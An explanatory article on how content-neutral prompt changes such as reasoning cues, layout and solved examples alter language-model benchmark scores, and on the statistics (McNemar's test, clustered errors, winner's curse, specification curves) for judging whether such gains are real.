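# How prompt changes that add no knowledge alter AI benchmark scores

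## What a benchmark score measures and what a prompt can change

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give an AI system to measure what it can do. The tester gives a language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply, each item as part of a prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives, including the item and any instructions, layout or examples the tester has added. A marking program or a second language model then grades the replies, and the score is usually the percentage of items answered correctly. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls such automated tests "a common measurement instrument". It says they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every aim an evaluator might have.

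Suppose two testers give a model the same four-option question about why the seasons change. One labels the options A to D and asks for a letter, while the other numbers them and asks for a full sentence. Neither gives the model any information about the seasons, yet their scores can differ, sometimes by a great deal. Anyone who uses scores to choose a model or judge its safety needs to know whether such a difference comes from the model or the prompt. To find out, researchers compare each changed prompt with a baseline prompt, which is a plain wording of the same questions.

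The prompt is one part of the test setup, also called a scaffold or harness. The setup also includes the tools, memory and computing budget the model may use and the method for reading its answers. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates task settings (how the model sees an item and may solve it) from scoring settings (how the evaluator marks the result). The setup can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three setups on the same general-assistant tasks. Changing the setup moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. That figure leaves out runs hit by a software fault. If those runs are marked wrong, the gap is 14 points. The simplest setup used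 a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

### Elicitation

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show an ability it already has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists techniques including prompting the model to break a task down, giving it tools, picking the best of several answers, and having groups of model copies criticise one another. According to the institute, research has found that elicitation can produce gains comparable to those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

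Elicitation effort is the work, computing and expertise that evaluators put into getting the best performance from a model. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give their evaluation teams adequate staff, computing and engineering support, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. They also agree to minimise under-elicitation, which is testing that gives a model a lower score than it could reach. The International Network warns of the opposite error, overfitting, where the evaluator tunes a prompt so closely to particular test items that the score overstates the model's ability.

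Official definitions of elicitation cover "unlocking or enhancing" abilities, and the techniques include internet access and further training, both of which can give a model new information. A model that finds an answer through a web search has shown that it can search, but it may not have known the answer beforehand. A gain from elicitation in this broad sense is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Stronger evidence requires a prompt change that adds no knowledge.

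### A test for "adds no knowledge"

A content-neutral prompt change gives the model no facts about an item beyond those the item already contains. A workable test is whether the added text is either the same for every item or built only from the item itself. "Think before you answer" passes because it never varies, and printing the question twice passes because the second copy comes from the first. A hint about the tilt of the Earth's axis fails because only someone who had worked out that item could have written it.

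To count as "built only from the item", text must be produced by a mechanical rule or by the model under test. If an expert or a stronger model rewrites the question to make it clearer, the new wording may contain some of the rewriter's understanding. Constant text can also contain subject knowledge, such as a page of formulas placed above every physics question, so the tester has to read it for facts as well as check that it is constant.

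Even an instruction that contains no fact about any individual item can raise a score by telling the model which kind of answer is usually correct. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, each with a cautious option and a bold one, and the cautious option is correct in 80 of them. A model that guesses at random will score about 50. If it is told to "prefer the cautious option" and obeys, it will score 80 without reading the questions. The car wash question, discussed later, gives evidence that real instructions can raise scores this way. The remedy is to change how often the cautious option is correct. If it is correct on half the items, the gain should vanish, and if it is correct on only 20 of the 100, the same instruction should lower the guessing model's score to 20.

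A tester who tries thirty wordings and keeps the best will tend to keep one that suits the answer key, even without intending to. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) calls the search for the best-scoring wording "prompt engineering" and distinguishes it from "prompt science", in which a researcher varies prompts to test a falsifiable claim about the model. The International Network tells evaluators to tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another, and lists failure to do so among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This guards against quirks of the tuning items, but not against a bias that runs through the whole benchmark, because the reserved items share it.

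### From repetition to tools

Prompt changes differ in how much they add. The table orders them from least to most.

| Change | What the model gains | Content-neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | A second copy of the same words | Yes |
| Changing the layout | Different labels, spacing or order | Yes |
| Asking for reasoning | Room to work before answering | Yes |
| Telling the model how to interpret | A general way of reading questions | Yes, if it favours no kind of answer |
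| Giving solved examples | The task, the answer format, perhaps a rule | Borderline |
| Supplying intermediate steps | Part of the solution | Borderline |
| Stating a relevant fact | Information about the item | No |
| Giving tools | A way to look things up or compute | No |

Asking a model to reason adds no knowledge to the prompt, but it lets the model do more computation before it answers. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) pointed out in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that when a model must give its answer in the first word of its reply, it has only a single pass through its network to work that answer out. A chain of thought, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, serves the same purpose as scratch paper for a person taking the test, because the text the model has written becomes input for its next steps.

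An interpretive prompt tells the model how to read a question, such as by first naming the goal or the speaker's intent. Reynolds and McDonell used an early version, the fragment "This problem asks us to", which leads the model to state a problem's purpose before solving it. Such a prompt is neutral as long as the model supplies the interpretation and the instruction doesn't favour a kind of answer.

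It is harder to say whether supplying intermediate steps adds knowledge. *STaD* (2026) gave models intermediate reasoning for problems they had failed. This raised scores more on two difficult sets, one of them about dates and times, where the models had solved between 18% and 46% of the problems unaided, than on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems where they already scored 78% or more. In principle the supplied values follow from the problem, so they add no outside facts, but the model no longer has to do all the work itself. The researchers say the gain does not reflect better capability, and they use it to find the step at which a model fails. They also ran a check that replaced the supplied values, and concluded that leaked information did not explain the effect. However, they counted a problem as solved if any of its assisted versions succeeded, which gives a model more than one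 chance.

### Do solved examples teach or remind?

A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. Examples that are the same for every item pass the first half of the neutrality test, but they might still teach the model something. The argument that they mostly don't goes back to Reynolds and McDonell, who proposed that examples usually help the model locate a task it has already learned. OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored higher the more examples its prompt contained, and a common interpretation was that the model learned from them on the spot.

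"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models: Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm" tested prompts on French-to-English translation, a useful case because ten sentence pairs are too few to teach anyone French. It scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. On the larger of two GPT-3 models, a rerun of OpenAI's prompt without examples scored 18.7, and adding ten examples raised the score to 27.9. A simpler prompt, with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it, scored 33.3 without examples. Adding one example to that prompt lowered the score to 27.6, while using ten brought it back to 33.4. The paper suggests, based on the outputs, that the model treated a single example as part of a continuing story.

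The evidence for this idea is limited. On the smaller model, the bare layout scored 23.5, below the ten-example prompt's 25.1. The highest score in the comparison was OpenAI's 38.3, achieved with 64 examples on the larger model, but Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test. They also tested only one translation task. Their most useful observation may be that, with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model often did not attempt a translation and instead wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores. They recommended that benchmarks report scores with and without such non-attempts, because misunderstanding the request is different from being unable to translate.

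Later researchers split the effect of examples into task recognition, which is working out what kind of answer the task calls for, and task learning, which is picking up the rule that connects questions to answers. In early experiments, researchers replaced the labels in the examples with meaningless symbols or shuffled which label went with which text, and the models kept a fair amount of their accuracy. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) linked the two effects to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in models such as Llama 3 8B. One set of heads steers the model towards the right family of labels and the other towards the correct label within it, and disabling them had separable effects.

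So Reynolds and McDonell correctly described part of what examples do. A related-work survey in *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that examples can also teach models pairings that their training never supplied. Those pairings are new knowledge, so few-shot prompts are a borderline case of prompts that add no knowledge.

### A score as three shares

A simple way to keep these effects apart is to treat a score as the product of three shares:

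score = knowledge present × knowledge used when present × answer accepted by the scorer

A benchmark score can be treated as the product of three shares: the share of items for which the model has the knowledge it needs, the share of those for which it uses that knowledge to answer correctly, and the share of those correct answers that are in a form the scorer accepts. If these are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.95, the score is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 57%. If a new prompt raises the second share from 0.75 to 0.90, the score becomes 68.4%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points with no new knowledge.

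We can't tell from the score alone that this is what happened, because raising knowledge from 0.80 to 0.96 and leaving the rest unchanged also gives 68.4%. A better answer format could not explain the gain here, since even perfect acceptance yields only 60%, but it could explain a gain of this size if the scorer were stricter. No prompt can take a model with these numbers above 80% unless the model gains knowledge or guesses some answers correctly.

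The product leaves out lucky guesses. If every item has two options and the model guesses whenever it fails to reach the answer, which here is 40% of the time, random guesses add 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.95, or 19 points, and the baseline becomes 76%. Better use of knowledge now raises the score to 81.7%, a gain of 5.7 points. Suppose instead that the tester tells the model to prefer the cautious option, the answer key marks that option correct in 80% of items, and the model follows the instruction only when guessing. The score then rises to 87.4%, which is twice the gain, even though the instruction does not help the model use its knowledge.

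The three shares are an accounting device, and researchers rarely measure them separately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) is an exception for the first two. It tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and separated the facts a model has stored from those it can recall. In the strongest models, storage was close to complete but recall was not. Letting models think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, with the largest gains on obscure facts and on questions asked in reverse. In the example above, that rate would raise use from 0.75 to between 0.85 and 0.91, so the rise to 0.90 is plausible. The rate may not hold for tasks other than recalling facts.

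For the third share, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same items in 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when the scorer compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. When a second language model judged the meaning of the written replies instead, average accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005, so nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to the template had come from the scoring.

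However, average scores can stay stable while individual answers change. Human raters checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, and gave the same verdict under all 12 templates on only 52% of the questions. The models ran without random sampling, so wording alone changed whether the answers to the other questions were right.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives more reason not to dismiss the effect of wording as a scoring problem. It examines the raw scores a model computes for each possible next word and finds that the template typically influences those scores more than the question does. This is compatible with the steadiness that Hua and colleagues report, because a shift in the raw scores changes a written answer only if it changes which word scores highest. Smaller shifts still affect scoring methods that use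 the probabilities.

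## Testing whether a prompt's gain is more than chance

A new wording usually turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, even when it is no better than the old one. The two groups are rarely the same size, so one prompt will often score higher by chance.

In an invented example, a model answers the same 200 items under a baseline prompt and under a prompt that adds a general instruction. It gets 120 right (60%) with the baseline and 134 right (67%) with the new prompt, a gain of 7 percentage points. With the new prompt, it gets 24 items right that it had missed before and misses 10 that it had got right, for a net gain of 14 items.

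| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Baseline wrong | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

### Counting the answers that changed

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 34 items whose result changed. If the prompts were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The tester therefore works out how often 34 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10. Writing C(34, k) for the number of ways to get k heads in 34 tosses, the chance of ten heads or fewer is

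[C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 10)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.012

An equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the tester doubles this figure and gets a p-value of about 0.024. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

This exact version of the test gives false alarms less often than its stated rate. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the example, the mid-p version gives a p-value of about 0.017.

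If the tester has only the two totals, the comparison is unpaired, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores, which measures how far the estimated difference typically strays by chance, is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Here it is about 4.8 points, so a gain of 7 points gives a p-value of about 0.14.

Fisher's exact test also compares two independent groups, but without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. It takes the 254 right answers among all 400 as fixed and computes how often a random division into two groups of 200 would leave a gap of at least 14 right answers. That probability is about 0.18. The test suits prompts run on separate sets of items, but it ignores the pairing when both prompts are run on the same items.

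Pairing helps because most of the uncertainty in a score comes from how hard the items happen to be, and both prompts are tested on the same items, so their results are correlated (0.64 here). Miller's paired formula scores each item +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change, then computes the standard error of the average. That standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point gain is plus or minus about 5.6 points, or roughly 1.4 to 12.6. The unpaired interval is plus or minus 9.4 points, which includes zero, and an unpaired comparison would need about 560 items per prompt to be as precise as the paired one.

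The same scores, 60% and 67%, can produce different paired results. If the model had gained 14 items and lost none, the exact p-value would be about 0.0001. If it had gained 60 and lost 46, p would be about 0.21. Readers can therefore check a paired comparison only if the tester publishes the results for each item.

### What the p-value leaves open

A p-value of 0.024 means that equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 24 times in 1,000. It is not the chance that the prompts are equally good, which also depends on how often such prompts work. Suppose one prompt idea in ten helps, and a test detects two-thirds of those that do. Of 1,000 ideas, about 67 will pass because they help, and up to 45 of the 900 that don't help will pass by luck. As many as 40% of the prompts that pass will therefore be useless.

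Confidence intervals and effect sizes such as Cohen's d measure the size of a gain, but a p-value does not. A p-value also can't show whether a gain came from better use of knowledge or from a bias that matches the answer key, since either can produce 24 gains and 10 losses. If the test was small, a large p-value is weak evidence of no effect. With this much disagreement between prompts, a test of 200 items would detect a true gain of 7 points only about two times in three.

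Miller gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. A tester with data like the example's would need about 1,450 to detect a 3-point gain four times in five. In his own illustration, which compares two models, Miller calculates 969 and so recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. His calculation contains an arithmetic error, and the correlation he assumes gives 727. Many specialised benchmarks have far fewer questions than either figure, so the practical lesson is much the same.

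### Variation from items, answers and wordings

The 7-point gain could have been larger or smaller with other test items, other sampled answers from the model, or a different wording of the instruction. Each of these sources of variation needs to be handled separately.

The choice of items adds no uncertainty to a claim about only these 200 items, but it does to a claim about similar items, so the interval for that claim should be wider. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. In *New Report*, its web summary of the report, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

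A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variation between questions remains.

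A model's temperature setting controls this randomness. In a similar true-or-false case, Miller shows that lowering the temperature until the model always gives its most likely answer triples the variance between items. The total variance of a single-answer score stays the same in his example, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it.

### Why more items do not fix a single wording

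If the tester claims only that this exact prompt helps, the wording is fixed and adds no uncertainty. Usually the claim is broader, for example that telling a model to identify the goal first improves its answers. The tested wording is then a sample of one from all the ways someone might have written that instruction.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the true gains of such wordings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error for the average gain of the whole prompt type is then roughly

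√(item variance / number of items + wording variance / number of wordings)

More items shrink only the first term. Keeping the example's level of disagreement gives these margins:

| Items | Wordings tested | 95% margin around the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | ±8.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | ±6.1 points |
| 20,000 | 1 | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | 10 | ±5.9 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | ±2.6 points |

Testing ten wordings on 200 items gives about the same precision as testing one wording on 20,000, with a tenth as many answers. The tester would also have to estimate the 3 points, which makes the true margins wider.

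Ignoring variation between judges and prompt wordings can make a large test more misleading than a small one. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used language models to judge paired chatbot replies and built 95% intervals from a single judge and a single wording. The intervals were meant to contain the average over three judges and five wordings. With 100 comparisons, they did so about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around the result for one judge and wording.

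The effect of wording varies widely between studies. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, Messing found average accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the final estimate. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the token limit cut them off. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format, but counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on which prompts a researcher accepts as rewordings of the same request.

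*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes a much larger share, roughly half the variance in most open models' results, to typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, paraphrases and other changes meant to preserve meaning. The figures are hard to compare with Messing's because Brittlebench measures how often individual answers flip, while Messing measures uncertainty in an average that already covers four wordings. Typos also lower scores more than paraphrases, which lowered most tested models' scores by less than 2 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their share includes any random variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper bound.

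A change of wording doesn't affect comparisons between models if it raises or lowers every model's score equally, but it can if different wordings favour different models. Suppose model A leads by 3 points under one wording and model B leads by 2 under another. A tester who uses only the first wording will become more certain of A's lead as items are added, but won't learn that B leads under the second. In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That count includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it overstates how often a clear lead reversed.

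*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports an extreme case, involving a score that researchers compute from a model's internal activity to gauge whether it recognises a test. Across 36 pairs of contrasting prompts, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The usual design, with one pair of prompts, had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited items would raise that only to 0.021, but unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four small models and do not concern benchmark accuracy, but the same arithmetic would apply to any score for which different prompts rank models differently.

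### Items that come in groups

McNemar's test and the simple intervals assume that each item is independent evidence. Many benchmarks violate that assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. A prompt that helps the model understand a passage may then improve its answers to several questions at once.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for the correlation between results within a group. Miller found that on DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error for one model's score was about three times the simple one. To compare two prompts, the tester applies the same correction to the differences between their scores on each item.

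A rough correction for grouped items multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the 200 invented items came from 40 passages with five questions each, and the gains and losses had a correlation of 0.2 within passages, the variance would rise by 80%. The interval for the 7-point gain would widen from ±5.6 points to ±7.6 and include zero.

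The correction needs enough groups to work. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems built from shared templates, with new names and numbers in each variant. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Simple 95% intervals had nearly the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

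Qiu also tried a cluster bootstrap. A bootstrap uses simulation instead of a formula to find the interval. The tester draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping both answers to each item together, then recomputes the gain. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the clustered version, the tester draws whole groups instead of single items. With ten templates, Qiu's cluster bootstrap interval contained the true score 85% of the time. On a software benchmark with all tasks from one code repository, the interval never contained the true score, because there was only one group to draw. Qiu then estimated the variation between groups from earlier results and widened the interval accordingly. For ordinary single-attempt scores, the widened interval contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

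For a simple average over many independent items, a bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary. The bootstrap is more useful when the sampling plan is complicated or the score is not a simple average.

### Small benchmarks

The interval formulas above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even at 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certain. Bootstrap intervals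 were also too narrow.

The paired formula can mislead when only a few items change. In a smaller version of the invented example, a prompt corrects four of 20 answers and spoils none, so the score rises by 20 points. The formula gives an interval of about 2 to 38 points, which excludes zero and so looks significant. But the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125, the probability that four fair coins all land the same way. With the original 34 changed items, the approximation makes less difference, and the bell-curve version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.016 against the exact 0.024.

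For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that works well near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. For paired comparisons they prefer a Bayesian method, the only kind that kept to its stated accuracy on small sets. The main single-score tests favoured the Bayesian interval because their data came from the same even spread of accuracies that it starts from. In further tests with other spreads, it still generally did no worse than the standard formula.

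### Mixed models

A mixed model is a regression that estimates several sources of variation together. A simple one for prompts is

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + effect of prompt type + item effect + wording effect

In a mixed-effects model, the effect of prompt type is "fixed" because it is the quantity the tester wants to know. Item and wording effects are "random" because the tested items and wordings are treated as a sample from a larger population. The model adds little to McNemar's test when the tester is comparing two specific prompts on independent items. It is worth using when an experiment has several wordings, models or repeated answers, and the tester wants to generalise beyond them.

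Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the simple averages and had narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. The mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST's summary, language models averaged about 83% both on problems about small tables and on problems about logical validity, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for the table problems.

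A mixed model can still leave out the most important variation, such as differences in how models react to a prompt's layout. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) applied one to questions about images, with option labels and separators as fixed effects and a random effect for each pairing of model and dataset. The random effect lets some pairings score higher overall, but the analysis assumes that a given layout helps or hurts all of them equally. If models react differently, the analysis needs an extra term that lets the layout's effect vary by model.

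It is also hard to estimate how much scores vary between prompt wordings from only a handful of wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reports an estimated variance between prompts of 0.053 in simulated ratings of language learners' replies, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Re-running one prompt would not have helped, because repeated runs show only run-to-run variation.

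### Picking the best of twenty wordings

So far the tester has chosen the prompt before seeing any scores. Suppose instead that someone tries 20 equally good wordings and picks the one with the highest score, and that each score carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning wording will appear about 3.7 points better than it is. The overstatement would average 2.3 points with five wordings and about 5 points with 100. If some wordings really are better, the winner depends partly on quality and the average overstatement is smaller.

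Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Luck that affects all wordings equally, such as an easy set of items, does not count towards the 2 points because it gives no wording an advantage.

Selecting the best of 20 wordings also invalidates its p-value. If all 20 were useless and their tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.024 would be nearly 40%. Tests that share items and a baseline are not fully independent, so the exact chance differs, but the problem remains.

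*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how much the winning prompt's score is overstated in systems where a model rewrites its own prompt and keeps the version that scores best. Each task had 600 separate items that were not used for selection. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 items used to choose the winner, the overstatement was about the size expected from random noise.

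Published scores show signs of the same process. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks. Most of the models had published scores above the median the study found across a range of plausible prompts. The study calls this "prompt hacking" but notes that it need not be deliberate, because developers may report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that keeping the test items private doesn't prevent this bias, because it comes from sampling noise.

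### Remedies for selection

The most direct remedy is to score the winning prompt on held-out items, as the International Network recommends, because its earlier luck does not carry over to new items. Holding items back makes the estimate less precise. If the tester splits the 200 invented items in half, a 7-point gain on the final 100 would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the tester could no longer rule out a gain of zero. Repeating the split many times makes better use of the data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated splits to evaluate the rule for choosing and reporting a winner after the search for prompts has ended. On a set of mathematics questions, its estimates were within 0.1 points of the reference value. Another method, which predicts prompt scores from 5% of the answers, was more than 8 points too low.

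When a tester wants to report on all 20 wordings, Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests share items. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The invented prompt's p-value of 0.024 would miss the 0.0025 limit if it were the smallest of the 20. With 34 changed items, the prompt would have needed at least 27 gains against 7 losses to pass. Holm's correction does not correct the best wording's inflated gain, so it does not replace a held-out set.

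Preregistration means writing down the prompts, items, scoring rule and statistical test before collecting the results. It lets readers see how many prompts the researchers planned to try and whether they changed the analysis afterwards, though it does not reduce noise. It also shows which patterns the researchers predicted and which they noticed only after seeing the data.

Even a prompt that passes these checks may work for a reason other than its content. Adding an instruction makes the prompt longer and changes its layout, and either change may affect the answers. A length-matched control replaces the instruction with neutral text of the same length in the same place. Suppose this filler raises the invented score from 120 to 130, which leaves the instruction only four items ahead of the filler. The tester has to compare those two prompts directly, again with McNemar's test. A significant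 gain over the baseline for the instruction but not for the filler doesn't show that the instruction is better than the filler, because the difference between them may be due to chance.

A specification curve removes the need to choose a single prompt. The researcher lists every defensible prompt in advance, runs them all, and plots the results from lowest to highest, marking the choices that went into each. If the 20 invented wordings had gains from −2 to +9 points and a median of +3, the curve would show that the 7-point result was among the better ones.

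Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied specification curve analysis to language models that stand in for survey respondents. They ran 600 specifications across six models on three questions from a 2024 US election survey. The expected difference between supporters of the two parties appeared in 95% of specifications on two questions and in 83% on the third. On gun control, question framing explained about two and a half times as much variation as the choice of model. A specification curve can still mislead if researchers leave out reasonable prompts or include many near-copies of a favourable one, so they need to justify their list of prompts as carefully as they would a single prompt.

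## "Let's think step by step" and repeating the question

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of adding the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", to every problem. It mainly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Google's much larger PaLM model made similar gains.

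The method used two prompts per item. The first gave the question and started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", which the model then continued. The second contained the question, the model's reasoning and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the scorer took the first number the model wrote next. The baseline put a similar answer phrase straight after the question, so the model had to produce a number almost at once.

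That answer phrase also affected the scores. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. The baseline scored 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that most replies were not usable answers. Reasoning raised the score to 91.4%. When Kojima and colleagues changed the answer phrase to a plain "The answer is", the baseline rose to 53.8% and the gain from reasoning fell from 79 points to 34. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions, the same change turned a 42-point gain into a 2-point loss. On MultiArith, the gain was still 57 points with the plainer phrase.

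Reasoning made little difference on two easier arithmetic sets whose problems need only one step. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the model's replies on that test contained sensible reasoning but then named several options instead of one.

### Other phrases

Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith. This selection shows the range:

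| Phrase after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| No phrase (baseline) | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
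| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The irrelevant phrases control for the extra words and the second prompt, and none beat the baseline. The only phrase in the table that states a fact about the world scored lowest. The low score for "reach an incorrect answer" is harder to interpret, because a model that reasoned well and followed the instruction would also score badly.

"Let's think step by step" was the best of 16 phrases on these items, so its narrow lead over "First," may be luck. Its lead of about 60 points over the irrelevant phrases is too large to be luck, and it also helped on other benchmarks. Later the same year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automated search to find a longer version ending "to be sure we have the right answer". This version scored 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, an improvement much smaller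 than the original gain.

### Why writing out the steps helps

Written reasoning helps because a model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) and can do only a limited amount of work in each pass. Writing out the steps lets it spread the work over several passes. Suppose a shop has 23 boxes of 12 pens, sells 140 pens and packs the rest in bags of 8. A model that must give the number of bags immediately has to multiply, subtract and divide in a single pass. If it first writes "23 × 12 = 276", the 276 becomes part of its input and the next step is only a subtraction, "276 − 140 = 136". It can then divide, "136 ÷ 8 = 17". As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the model produces this reasoning by ordinary next-word prediction, so adding "Let's think step by step" only changes which words are likely to come next.

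The steps help only if they come before the answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answering a problem about mixed drinks. The model first gave a wrong answer, 16 litres, and then worked its way to the correct answer, 15. But it kept going, made more errors and ended by confirming 16.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether a model's later steps depend on what it wrote earlier. The tests used long additions, where the correct carried digits are known, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers published versions from three successive stages of training. Dalton blocked the model's access to passages of its own reasoning and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the final version, blocking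 a passage about a carry had more effect than blocking a random passage. Dalton also gave each version reasoning that another had written. All three versions reached similar accuracy from the same reasoning, and all three did better with reasoning from the final version, so much of the benefit seems to come from the text itself.

In that experiment, only the final version answered significantly more additions correctly with reasoning than without. Its modest gain of 6.2 points was not significantly larger than the earliest version's. Dalton counted only problems on which the model finished its reply, and the final version sometimes failed to stop.

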